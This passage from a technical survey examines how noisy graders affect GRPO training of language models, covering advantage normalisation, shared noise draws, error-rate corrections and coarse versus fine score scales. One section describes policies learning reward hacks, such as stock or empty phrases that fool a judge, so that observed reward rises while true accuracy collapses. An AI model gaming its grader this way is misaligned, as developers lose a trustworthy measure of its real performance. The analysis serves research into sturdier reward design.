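The proof splits the error into a part from sampling particular responses and a part from grading noise. The noise averages to zero for every response, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their mean squares add. The bound leaves out the first part, so the real error is larger than the bound.

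Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts with small reward variance get disproportionately noisy updates. However, their observed variance includes the noise, so the ratio of noise variance to observed variance is one minus the reliability and cannot exceed 1. In the worked example, the bound rises fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8 times the mean of |s|²/K. Even if the quality differences vanished, it could rise only fivefold.

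Without the division, the bound is the noise variance times the mean of |s|²/K, which stays the same as quality differences shrink. This does not make the mean-centred gradient more reliable for a single prompt, because the division rescales the useful part of the gradient along with the noise. What matters is the ratio between them, and Wang and colleagues bound that as well:

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √K × observed standard deviation / noise standard deviation

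This limit is loose. If eight responses were equally good, there would be nothing to learn from them, but the formula would still allow a ratio of 2.8. The proof also works with the standard deviation of quality in place of the observed standard deviation, which gives a tighter limit. For eight responses, the tighter limit falls from 5.7 early in training to 1.4 late in training, with or without the division.

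The theorem assumes that the prompt's mean reward and standard deviation are known, whereas GRPO estimates them from a few responses. It also assumes that responses are independent and that noise has the same variance for every response to a prompt. Pass-or-fail graders usually violate the equal-variance assumption. For example, a grader that makes only false negatives has noise on correct responses and none on wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues' judges would violate it too if a group mixed good and bad plans. Their score variance for eight-person plans was 1.10 for medium and high quality but only 0.25 for low quality, probably because bad plans already score near the bottom of the scale. A policy that improves from bad plans to decent ones could therefore get noisier scores as well as a narrower spread.

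The bound covers only call noise. In the theorem, a persistent error is part of the response's average reward, so the bound could be zero even for a grader with large persistent errors.

### Training with and without the division

Li and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation while developing DARLING, a training method that rewards responses for being both good and different from one another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division on 10,000 prompts from real users, with eight responses per prompt graded by a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They made this comparison for three versions of the reward. The first used quality alone, and the other two multiplied quality by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group.

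| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with → without division | ArenaHard creative-writing win rate, with → without | Distinct answers, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

(AlpacaEval and ArenaHard ask a judge, here GPT-4o, to compare a model's responses with a baseline's. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.)

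Dropping the division improved eight of the nine results, including all three AlpacaEval scores, which rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points. But Li and colleagues trained only one model per configuration, so some of the differences may come from the random seed. The error margins for the two quality-only ArenaHard scores also overlap.

It is also unclear whether noise caused the improvement. Li and colleagues did not measure how noisy their grader was. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so most of its error would be persistent rather than call noise. Removing the division also changes the reward's weight relative to a KL penalty, which could affect the results even with a perfect grader.

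Li and colleagues also trained models on competition maths, with a checker that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They report that the division made little difference there. They argue that the variance in such rewards comes entirely from real differences between the responses, so the division has no noise to amplify. In the maths experiment in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, the division raised accuracy by about four points, which suggests that it can help when rewards are reliable. If one response in eight finds the correct answer to a hard problem, a large advantage for that response is useful.

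This depends on the checker being accurate. A checker that always rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" can give a group of correct answers mixed scores. The division is also harmless if every prompt has about the same observed spread throughout training, because it then multiplies all the advantages by one constant. The developer can get the same effect by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and adjusting the KL coefficient to match.

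### What mean-centring leaves in place

Subtracting the mean without dividing stops the multiplier from growing. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the noise in the advantages stays at 1, while that of the quality part falls from 2 to 0.5. Prompts with little real variation therefore have less influence on the update. But noise still makes up 80% of the squared advantages in the late group, and the share of responses that get the wrong sign is the same as with dividing.

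If the quality spread narrows on every prompt at once, the optimizer can undo part of the benefit of mean-centring. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. When all the gradients shrink together, Adam scales them back up. Mean-centring still gives reliable prompts more weight than unreliable ones in the same batch, but it may not make updates much smaller late in training.

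Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients from each. The gradient from the rewards grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus (a term that encourages varied word choice) was about the same in all six groups. On prompts with little reward variance, where advantages are small, the KL penalty and entropy bonus can therefore outweigh what the policy learns from the task.

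Wang and colleagues deal with this by leaving low-variance prompts out of each update. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, their filter raised the best success rate from 17% to 38% and prevented the collapse that occurred without it. Sokoban's rules determine the rewards, so high variance means that some attempts really went better than others. With a noisy judge, the filter could select the wrong prompts. A prompt with a quality spread of 0.5 and call noise of 2 has an observed variance of 4.25, so it would rank above a prompt with a quality spread of 1.5 and call noise of 0.5, whose observed variance is 2.5.

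### Sharing one noise draw across a group

When the developer controls a source of noise, such as simulated tool failures, they can use the same random draw for all eight responses in a group and a new draw for the next group. Sakib calls these paired rollouts. Each response still faces the same risks as it would with a separate draw.

If the noise adds the same amount to every reward in the group, it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean. If all the call noise in the late example were shared like this, the variance of the difference between two rewards would fall from 2 × (0.25 + 1) = 2.5 to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. With wrongful rejections, a shared draw makes the grader reject all the correct responses in a group or none, so groups of eight correct responses never receive mixed rewards. Sakib found no spurious variance in 3,989 of these all-correct groups when training used a shared draw.

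Sakib gives an example showing that more accurate comparisons can make the gradient noisier. The policy chooses between two actions, A and B, with equal probability, and only A is correct. The grader rejects 10% of correct choices, and each group has eight responses. Sharing the draw reduces the variance of reward differences by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but more than doubles the variance of the gradient, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

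With perfect grading, a group of four As and four Bs produces a gradient of 0.25 toward A. If the grader wrongly rejects one A, the gradient falls to 0.1875, because the other three As still push the policy toward A. If a shared draw makes the grader reject all four, the gradient falls to zero. Independent errors partly average out within the group, but shared errors don't.

The result changes if each response affects different parameters. A wrongful rejection then makes one good response less likely, and the other responses cannot compensate. In the idealised case where the responses' vectors s are equally long and all at right angles, sharing the draw reduces the gradient's variance whenever a group has at least two correct responses. For graders that only make random false negatives, Sakib proves that sharing reduces the variance of the mean-centred gradient exactly when

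mean of |g|² < (1/G²) × mean of Σ |s − s̄|²

Here g is the group's gradient with perfect grading, s̄ is the group's average s, and the sum runs over the correct responses. The left side is large when the responses all push in the same direction, and the right side is large when they push in many different directions.

Language models have millions or billions of parameters, so different responses may well push them in different directions. Sakib tested this on eight saved versions of the back-office model. The left side was only 19% to 27% of the right side, and sharing the draw reduced gradient variance by 21% to 30% under wrongful rejections. For tool faults, where the formula does not apply, the measured reduction was 40% to 63%. Sakib did not calculate error margins for these reductions, and all eight versions came from two runs of one small model, both trained with tool faults. Lower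 gradient variance also may not speed up learning, and a training trial would be needed to test whether it does.

Sharing a draw also produces more uniform groups, which provide no learning signal. Under tool faults, 52% to 54% of groups with a shared draw were uniform, compared with about 13% of groups with independent draws. When the draw is shared, one unlucky pattern of faults can make all eight attempts fail.

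A developer using a language-model judge can make only some of the noise the same for every response in a group. If the wording of the judge's instructions varies during training, using one wording for the whole group cancels any leniency that the wording causes equally for all eight responses. Noise from the judge's random choice of words is harder to make uniform, because the same random seed can lead to different errors on different responses.

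## What grader errors do over a whole training run

Over thousands of updates, random errors mostly cancel and leave a weaker signal, while errors that the policy can reproduce build up.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a pass-or-fail grader passes each wrong response with probability FP and rejects each correct response with probability FN, whatever else the response contains. A wrong response then earns FP on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FN. If the true reward r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

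average observed reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × r = FP + J × r

Every response gets the FP term, so subtracting the group's mean removes it:

average advantage = J × (r − group mean of r)

On average, random errors multiply each mean-centred advantage by J. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so the average update points in the right direction but is only 70% as large as it should be. If J is negative, the grader passes wrong responses more often than correct ones, and the average update points in the wrong direction.

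Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a whole run. Theirs is a mean-field analysis, which replaces the random samples in each group with their averages, as if groups were infinitely large. In the simplest version, one parameter sets the probability p that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. The average update to that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. With standard-deviation normalisation, the gap is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A small change in the parameter changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so that factor appears twice:

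rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so p falls toward zero when J is positive. When J is negative, p rises toward one and the policy unlearns what it could do. When J is zero, p doesn't change on average, but it still drifts because of random sampling.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J change the rate of learning but not its endpoint. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. That is right for a prompt the policy solves half the time, but on easy prompts errors also raise σ, which slows learning further. With 25% false positives and 25% false negatives, the equation gives about a quarter of the error-free speed once the policy solves the prompt 95% of the time.

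### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per group and no KL penalty. They ran unit tests on each program, then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
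|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The score moved in the direction predicted by the sign of J in every setting. The claim about equal endpoints is still open, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, because training stopped while the noisy runs were behind. The score fell much faster at a J of −0.1 than the equation suggests. The effect should have been a third as strong as at a J of 0.3, but the score moved four to seven times as far. Rad and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training software automatically fails responses over the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

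J alone does not determine how much damage grader errors do. In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite. In the long run, p should fall in proportion to 1/t² after t steps if the grader makes no false negatives, and only in proportion to 1/t if it makes some.

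A better explanation is that these runs never left the early stage. Of 100 responses from the untrained model, about 13 are correct. The grader with 70% false positives passes all 13, along with 61 wrong ones. The grader with 70% false negatives passes only four, all correct. Rewards from the first grader vary more, so dividing by their standard deviation leaves a smaller gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses (0.68, against 1.56 for the second). In groups of eight the difference between the graders is smaller (0.60 against 0.75), because the second grader fails all eight responses in 73% of groups. On prompts that the policy nearly always solves, the grader with false positives gives the larger gap. A developer training on hard prompts therefore has more reason to worry about false positives than false negatives, even when the errors are random.

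### What a KL penalty changes

The equation above has no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that adding one makes the policy settle where the pull toward the reference model balances the push from the rewards. The final policy is better than the reference model if J is positive, equally good if J is zero, and worse if J is negative, though even when J is negative the penalty prevents a total collapse.

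El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that under a KL penalty, the policy settles at a strictly lower accuracy with random grading errors than with perfect grading, so more training can't make up for the errors. The size of the gap depends on the penalty's coefficient. If the reference model solves a prompt 30% of the time and the grader has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, their formula gives a final solve rate of 91% at a coefficient of 0.5, compared with almost 100% for a perfect grader. At 0.04, the coefficient used in *DeepSeekMath*, both rates are practically 100%. With a coefficient that small, a run that ends below its error-free counterpart is more likely to have stopped too early than to have reached a lower limit.

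### Why some studies find noise harmless and others find it destructive

The published experiments look contradictory. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and inverted all the test results for a random share of groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached without errors, on a scale where 100 means passing every test. At 30% it was two points lower. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a somewhat larger loss is possible at that rate. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 (summarised by Gupta and Joshi).

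In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using wrong answers the model itself had produced as the reference answers. An earlier study had reported that training entirely on such labels lowered the MATH-500 score by less than five points. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those supposedly wrong labels were acceptable answers. After they removed these, the drop was 9 points.

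| Study | Model and test | Error | Rate | Result against error-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Random, separate for each response | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 18.6% against 20.8% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Random, shared by the group | 10% | 89.1 against 90.0 (best score) |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Random, separate for each response | 10% | 86.4 against 90.0 (best score) |
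| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Random, shared by the question | 40% | 72.0% against 75.9% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests | The model's own wrong answers as labels | 10% | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests | The model's own wrong answers as labels | 100% | 9.8 points lower |

The two papers' results are more alike than their titles suggest. With half of the labels wrong, the best algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried lost a little over three points on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues found a similar loss when they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions.

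The rates also count different things. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one common wrong answer 20% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If all the rewards for this question are flipped, every correct response fails and every wrong one passes, so J is −1. If the common wrong answer becomes the label, every correct response still fails, but only a third of the wrong ones pass, so J is −1/3. If half of the questions have one of these faults and the other half are graded perfectly, the average J is zero with flipped rewards and +1/3 with wrong labels. Consistent with this, Lv and colleagues saw no learning when they flipped the rewards on half of the questions, while Zhu and Kang's policy still learned with half of its labels wrong.

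The comparison within Plesner and colleagues' experiments shows why it matters whether errors are shared. An inverted group has all its advantages multiplied by −1. With inversion probability e, the average is

(1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A

where A is the error-free advantage. At 10%, the average update keeps 80% of its size, and groups of equally good programs still produce no update. Separate flips give the same J of 0.8, but they also give mixed rewards to 81% of groups in which all 16 programs are correct. The larger spread also shrinks the real signal when the algorithm divides by it. For a prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time, separate flips leave about 64% of the error-free advantage gap in groups of 16. The cost of 3.6 points in the table rests on two seeds, but GLM4 9B showed a similar loss (86.6 against 90.5, with one noisy run).

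In another experiment with this design, Plesner and colleagues varied the false positive and false negative rates separately. For each group of responses, one random draw decided whether every passed test became a fail, and another decided whether every failed test became a pass. If only one of these happens, all responses in the group get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse, as Plesner and colleagues point out.

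Random flips change each time a question comes up, so a good answer that fails in one epoch will probably pass in the next. A wrong label stays the same for the whole run. Zhu and Kang found that average reward during training was 149% higher when the labels were the model's own wrong answers than when they were correct, since the model already tended to give those answers. Its outputs also became less varied (entropy was 9% lower), which left fewer chances to find the right answer.

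When Zhu and Kang trained a model on 100% wrong labels, it did better than the untrained model on single attempts and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. J is negative for a question with a wrong label, which might suggest that accuracy would fall to zero. Presumably the habit of formatting an answer carries over to new questions, while a particular wrong answer does not. Some Qwen models improve even on random rewards, so scores for this family can hide damage. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per question, the model trained on wrong labels did worse than the untrained one.

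Random labels did more harm than the model's own errors. When each question was labelled with a random integer, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A possible reason, based on the equation, is that J is slightly negative, because correct answers always fail and wrong ones occasionally pass by coincidence. Standard-deviation normalisation also gives a lone pass in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87, so these rare coincidences are weighted heavily.

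Human errors can also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. Training lasted ten epochs, so each error appeared ten times.

Training settings can turn a slowdown into a large drop in score. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and without clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised the score under noise by about six points. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping barely matters when updates are small, so its benefit here suggests that some updates were large.

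Whether a run collapses also depends on the model. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and the Qwen model had tolerated 40%. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular run will avoid collapse. J describes the average update, and variance can make a run fail long before the errors average out.

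### Errors the policy can learn to produce

J also assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that a judge passes every response with a certain feature, such as a stock phrase, and that these responses are always wrong. The average mean-centred advantage of a response with the feature is

advantage = pass rate with the feature − average pass rate

As long as this is positive, training makes the feature more common, so undeserved rewards become more common too. If the share of responses with the feature rises from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight with at least one such response rises from about 8% to 57%.

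The table follows such a policy. It assumes that ordinary attempts stay at a 60% success rate and that the judge makes no other errors:

| Responses with the feature | Observed reward | True reward | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 22% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 71% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.06 | 96% | 0.04 |

An audit before training would find a J of 0.98, which is better than most real graders achieve. J then stays positive throughout training, while true reward falls by 90%. The rule that learning succeeds when J is positive fails here because the grader's errors depend on something the policy controls.

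Growth slows near the end because the average pass rate catches up with that of responses with the feature. Growth might also never start if the policy learns to solve the problems nearly every time before the feature spreads, because the shortcut then offers hardly any advantage. Exploitation is therefore most likely on prompts where honest attempts rarely succeed.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues that fits this account. The researchers built arithmetic tasks with an accurate checker, then made it also pass any response with a chosen feature. The drop in accuracy depended on the feature's advantage multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. With one feature, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, and with another it stayed stuck at 64.3%. A feature that earned the undeserved reward only half the time did not spread, as one would expect when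 trying to solve the problem earns more reward.

Accurate grades must be frequent to interrupt the loop. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grader on every tenth step, runs that had been stuck were able to learn, though more slowly. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature.

Policies find such features in ordinary judges without anyone planting them. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of outputs ended up as the same empty phrase. In the experiment where five of ten runs collapsed, the empty responses took over within about 170 steps. Training the judge further on known examples of this kind cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found inputs that the improved judge misgraded 9% to 31% of the time.

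Plesner and colleagues may have seen a milder case when they replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 70.4 after about 40 steps and ended at 65.2, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 87.1. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues trained once with each judge and did not establish that the policy was exploiting a particular weakness.

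False positives can also remain harmless for a whole run. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2. The share of undeserved passes did not grow over 800 steps, perhaps because the faulty programs that passed had too little in common for the policy to learn from them.

A policy can also learn to avoid false negatives that depend on a feature of the answer. When a checker rejected answers in English, one policy switched to Chinese. If a policy can't avoid the false negatives, it usually performs worse but doesn't collapse. In one comparison, a policy trained with an answer checker's natural false negatives reached 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when researchers corrected them.

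### Correcting rewards with known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, it seems natural to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction solves the formula for average observed reward for r:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

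With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a pass becomes a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.286 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.143. Correct responses pass 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, which is their true reward. Wrong responses pass 10% of the time, so their average is also their true reward, 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

The correction leaves individual rewards as unreliable as before and multiplies their random variation by 1/J, which is 1.43 when J is 0.7 and 5 when J is 0.2.

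Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction if it normalises the rewards afterwards, because subtracting the mean removes the correction's shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes its scaling. Suppose four of eight responses pass. Without the correction, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The correction changes the rewards to 1.286 and −0.143, which have a mean of 0.571 and a standard deviation of 0.714. The advantages are then (1.286 − 0.571)/0.714 = +1 and (−0.143 − 0.571)/0.714 = −1, the same as before.

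If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the stretch remains, but with the same error rates on every prompt it amounts to a higher learning rate. Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using the corrected values directly as the responses' weights in the update. This also changes the scale of the updates, so some of the improvement over ordinary GRPO may come from that change rather than from correcting the errors.

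Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each pass by FN and each fail by FN − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Making wrong responses less likely leaves more probability for correct ones, so the average update has the right direction. The correction also avoids dividing by J, which would enlarge the variation.

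Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate of a rule-based grader during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the responses it rejects. Suppose the rule passes 400 of 1,000 responses and the model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected ones. If the model accepts 10 of them, about 100 of the 600 were correct, and the false-negative rate is 100/(400 + 100) = 20%. This assumes that the model's grades are right and that the rule passes no incorrect responses.

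The corrections work best on errors that match their assumptions. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. The corrections by Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points on the errors that real graders make. El Mansouri and colleagues, who estimated error rates for existing reward models, gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

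Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on the model's own wrong answers, with half of the labels wrong. Although they supplied the true error rates, the correction did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and neither did the four other modified algorithms they tried, including Dr. GRPO. On the database queries, policies trained with the forward correction remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected examples.

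An average error rate is of little use when the errors are confined to particular questions. If the grader fails correct answers on half of the questions and passes them on the rest, the overall false-negative rate is about 50%, and the forward correction gives every pass +0.5 and every fail −0.5. On a question with a wrong label, the correct answer still gets −0.5 and the wrong answer that matches the label gets +0.5, unless someone fixes the label.

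Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a grader error that a model could exploit. Both formulas always give a pass more weight than a fail, so responses with a feature that reliably earns a pass would keep their advantage over honest attempts.

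## Choosing between coarse and fine score scales

Correcting a pass-or-fail reward for known error rates still leaves it with only two values. A developer can often get a finer score from the same grader, for example by asking a judge for a number from 0 to 10. Finer scores produce fewer ties, but the advantages then also reflect smaller, less reliable differences between scores.

### What a coarse scale loses

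A coarse scale can give the same reward to responses of different quality, which makes them indistinguishable to the algorithm. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that receive the same reward. In OpenAI's GDPR example, two of the eight answers were graded 1, two 0.75 and three 0.5, so 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 of the 28 pairs tied, a tie rate of 18%. With a single pass mark at 0.5, seven answers would pass and 21 pairs would tie (75%).

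When all the responses tie, the group is uniform. If each of G responses passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With pass/fail scoring, the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same score is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 6% at 70%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. On a scale with more levels, the chance is the sum of the probabilities that all eight get each level. If the policy kept producing GDPR answers in the same proportions, 34% of groups would have uniform scores with the pass mark, but only 0.04% would with the five-level rubric.

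Some ties are correct. Eight equally good answers should all get the same reward. A tie loses information only when a trusted grader would have found a difference between the answers.

A coarse scale also makes noise more damaging near a cut-off. Suppose a judge rates each response on a 10-point scale, with call noise of 1 point, but reports only whether the rating is above 5. A response that deserves 5.5 then fails 31% of the time and receives no reward when it does. A response that deserves 8 fails only about 0.1% of the time because it is far from the cut-off. If the judge reported the rating itself, the same noise would usually move the score by about a tenth of the scale.

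To see both losses together, we can ask how much of the variance in scores within a group tracks true quality (the squared correlation between the two). If the grader makes no persistent errors and reports its full impression, this equals its reliability. Sorting the impressions into a few levels reduces it. The table assumes bell-shaped quality and noise, and cut-offs in the best possible places:

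| Levels | Share of the squared correlation kept | Squared correlation if reliability was 0.8 | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.51 | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 0.65 | 36% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.74 | 23% |
| 8 | 97% | 0.77 | 15% |
| Continuous | 100% | 0.80 | 0% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra levels. The figures for two levels apply only when the pass mark is in the middle of the group. If 90% of responses pass, the scores keep only 34% of the squared correlation, which falls to 0.27. With a fixed pass mark, the pass rate rises like this as the policy improves during training.

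### What a fine scale costs under normalisation

A finer scale separates more responses, including some whose scores differ for no good reason, and standard-deviation normalisation can then make a trivial difference as influential as a large one. Suppose seven responses get the same score and the eighth scores one step, δ, higher. The group's mean lies δ/8 above the seven equal scores, so the eighth response is 7δ/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is √7 × δ/8, and the size of the step cancels:

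advantage = (7δ/8) / (√7 × δ/8) = √7 = 2.65

The other seven responses get −0.38 each. These are the same advantages as for one pass and seven failures, even if the scores are 7.01 and 7.00. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this does little to stop tiny score differences from producing large advantages. With a constant of 0.0001 and a score difference of 0.001, the highest-scoring response still gets an advantage of 2.03.

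Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, calculated how large this effect can get. They trained models to answer Reddit requests for recommendations, such as films, and one reward they tried was the share of people in the thread who had suggested the same title. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a group of eight responses with mixed rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can favour one group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. When rewards are shares, a title suggested by one person out of 40 earns 0.025, and a title suggested by all 40 earns 1. If only one response in the group earns anything, its advantage is 2.65 in both cases, so the division scales up the smaller reward 40 times as much as the larger one.

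One of their runs with shares as rewards went badly wrong after about 850 steps, when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. That run had no length control for the model's lists, which may have contributed. With length control and a different model, the averaged reward trained normally and finished level with a 0-or-1 reward (a difference of −0.08 points, 95% confidence interval −0.45 to +0.29). They describe the 40-fold enlargement as a worst case.

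Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation avoids this problem, because the eighth response's advantage is then 0.875δ and shrinks with the step. Using one standard deviation for all the groups in a batch also keeps small differences small.

### True-or-false verdicts compared with ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a finer scale trains better policies. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The judge graded each criterion separately, either as true/false or on a scale from 0 to 10. Two policies, two judges and four test sets gave 16 matched comparisons. A stronger model that had no part in training scored all of them.

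Ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They led in seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Across all 16, ratings led by an average of 0.7 points out of 100.

This is weak evidence for ratings. Sixteen coin tosses produce ten or more heads 23% of the time, and the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means overlap in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Ratings were ahead in four of the other five. In a follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings were ahead on three of four test sets, but those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate noisy results.

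Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and lowered the share of uniform groups in seven. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the better training results. However, the true-or-false rewards were already fairly fine-grained, because each one summed the verdicts on several criteria. Early in training, these rewards had tie rates between 26% and 38%, and only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. A grader that gives a single verdict on the whole response would leave more room for improvement, but the experiment did not include one.

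Another result from the same study suggests that ties may matter less than expected. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, the tie rate rose from 35% to 69% and the share of uniform groups from 6% to 39%. But the policy's scores on the two medical tests hardly changed (26.2% against 26.1%, and 32.3% against 32.1%). The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run, so the difference may have been smaller later.

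How the developer asks for grades can also produce ties. Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess all the criteria in one call, which is cheaper. With the smaller judge and scientific questions, this raised the share of uniform groups from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other, and three of the four test scores fell. The judge also became more lenient and less accurate, so the ties may not have caused the lower scores.

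Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings agreed less with the labels from stronger models in all four settings, although this was the judge whose ratings trained better policies than its verdicts did. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% correct, whereas a wrong verdict counts as 0%. Ratings were also more stable across repeated calls in seven of eight settings, but agreement between calls is scored the same way. Ratings that vary between 4 and 6 still get at least 80% agreement, while any mismatch between true and false counts as complete disagreement.

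### Merging scores that are too close to tell apart

Reward models have the opposite problem, because their continuous scores almost never tie. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. One of the paper's prompts, "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", has several correct answers. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

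These are persistent errors, and Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to exploit them. They propose measuring two things:

- discriminative ability: how often the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance, ε
- specificity: how often two equally good responses get scores within ε of each other

A simple model shows how a grader can rank well and still be oversensitive. Suppose true quality comes in whole levels, and the grader adds an error spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level. A better response then always scores higher, but equally good responses practically never get the same score. A tolerance only partly solves this. For responses one level apart, with ε measured in levels,

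discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

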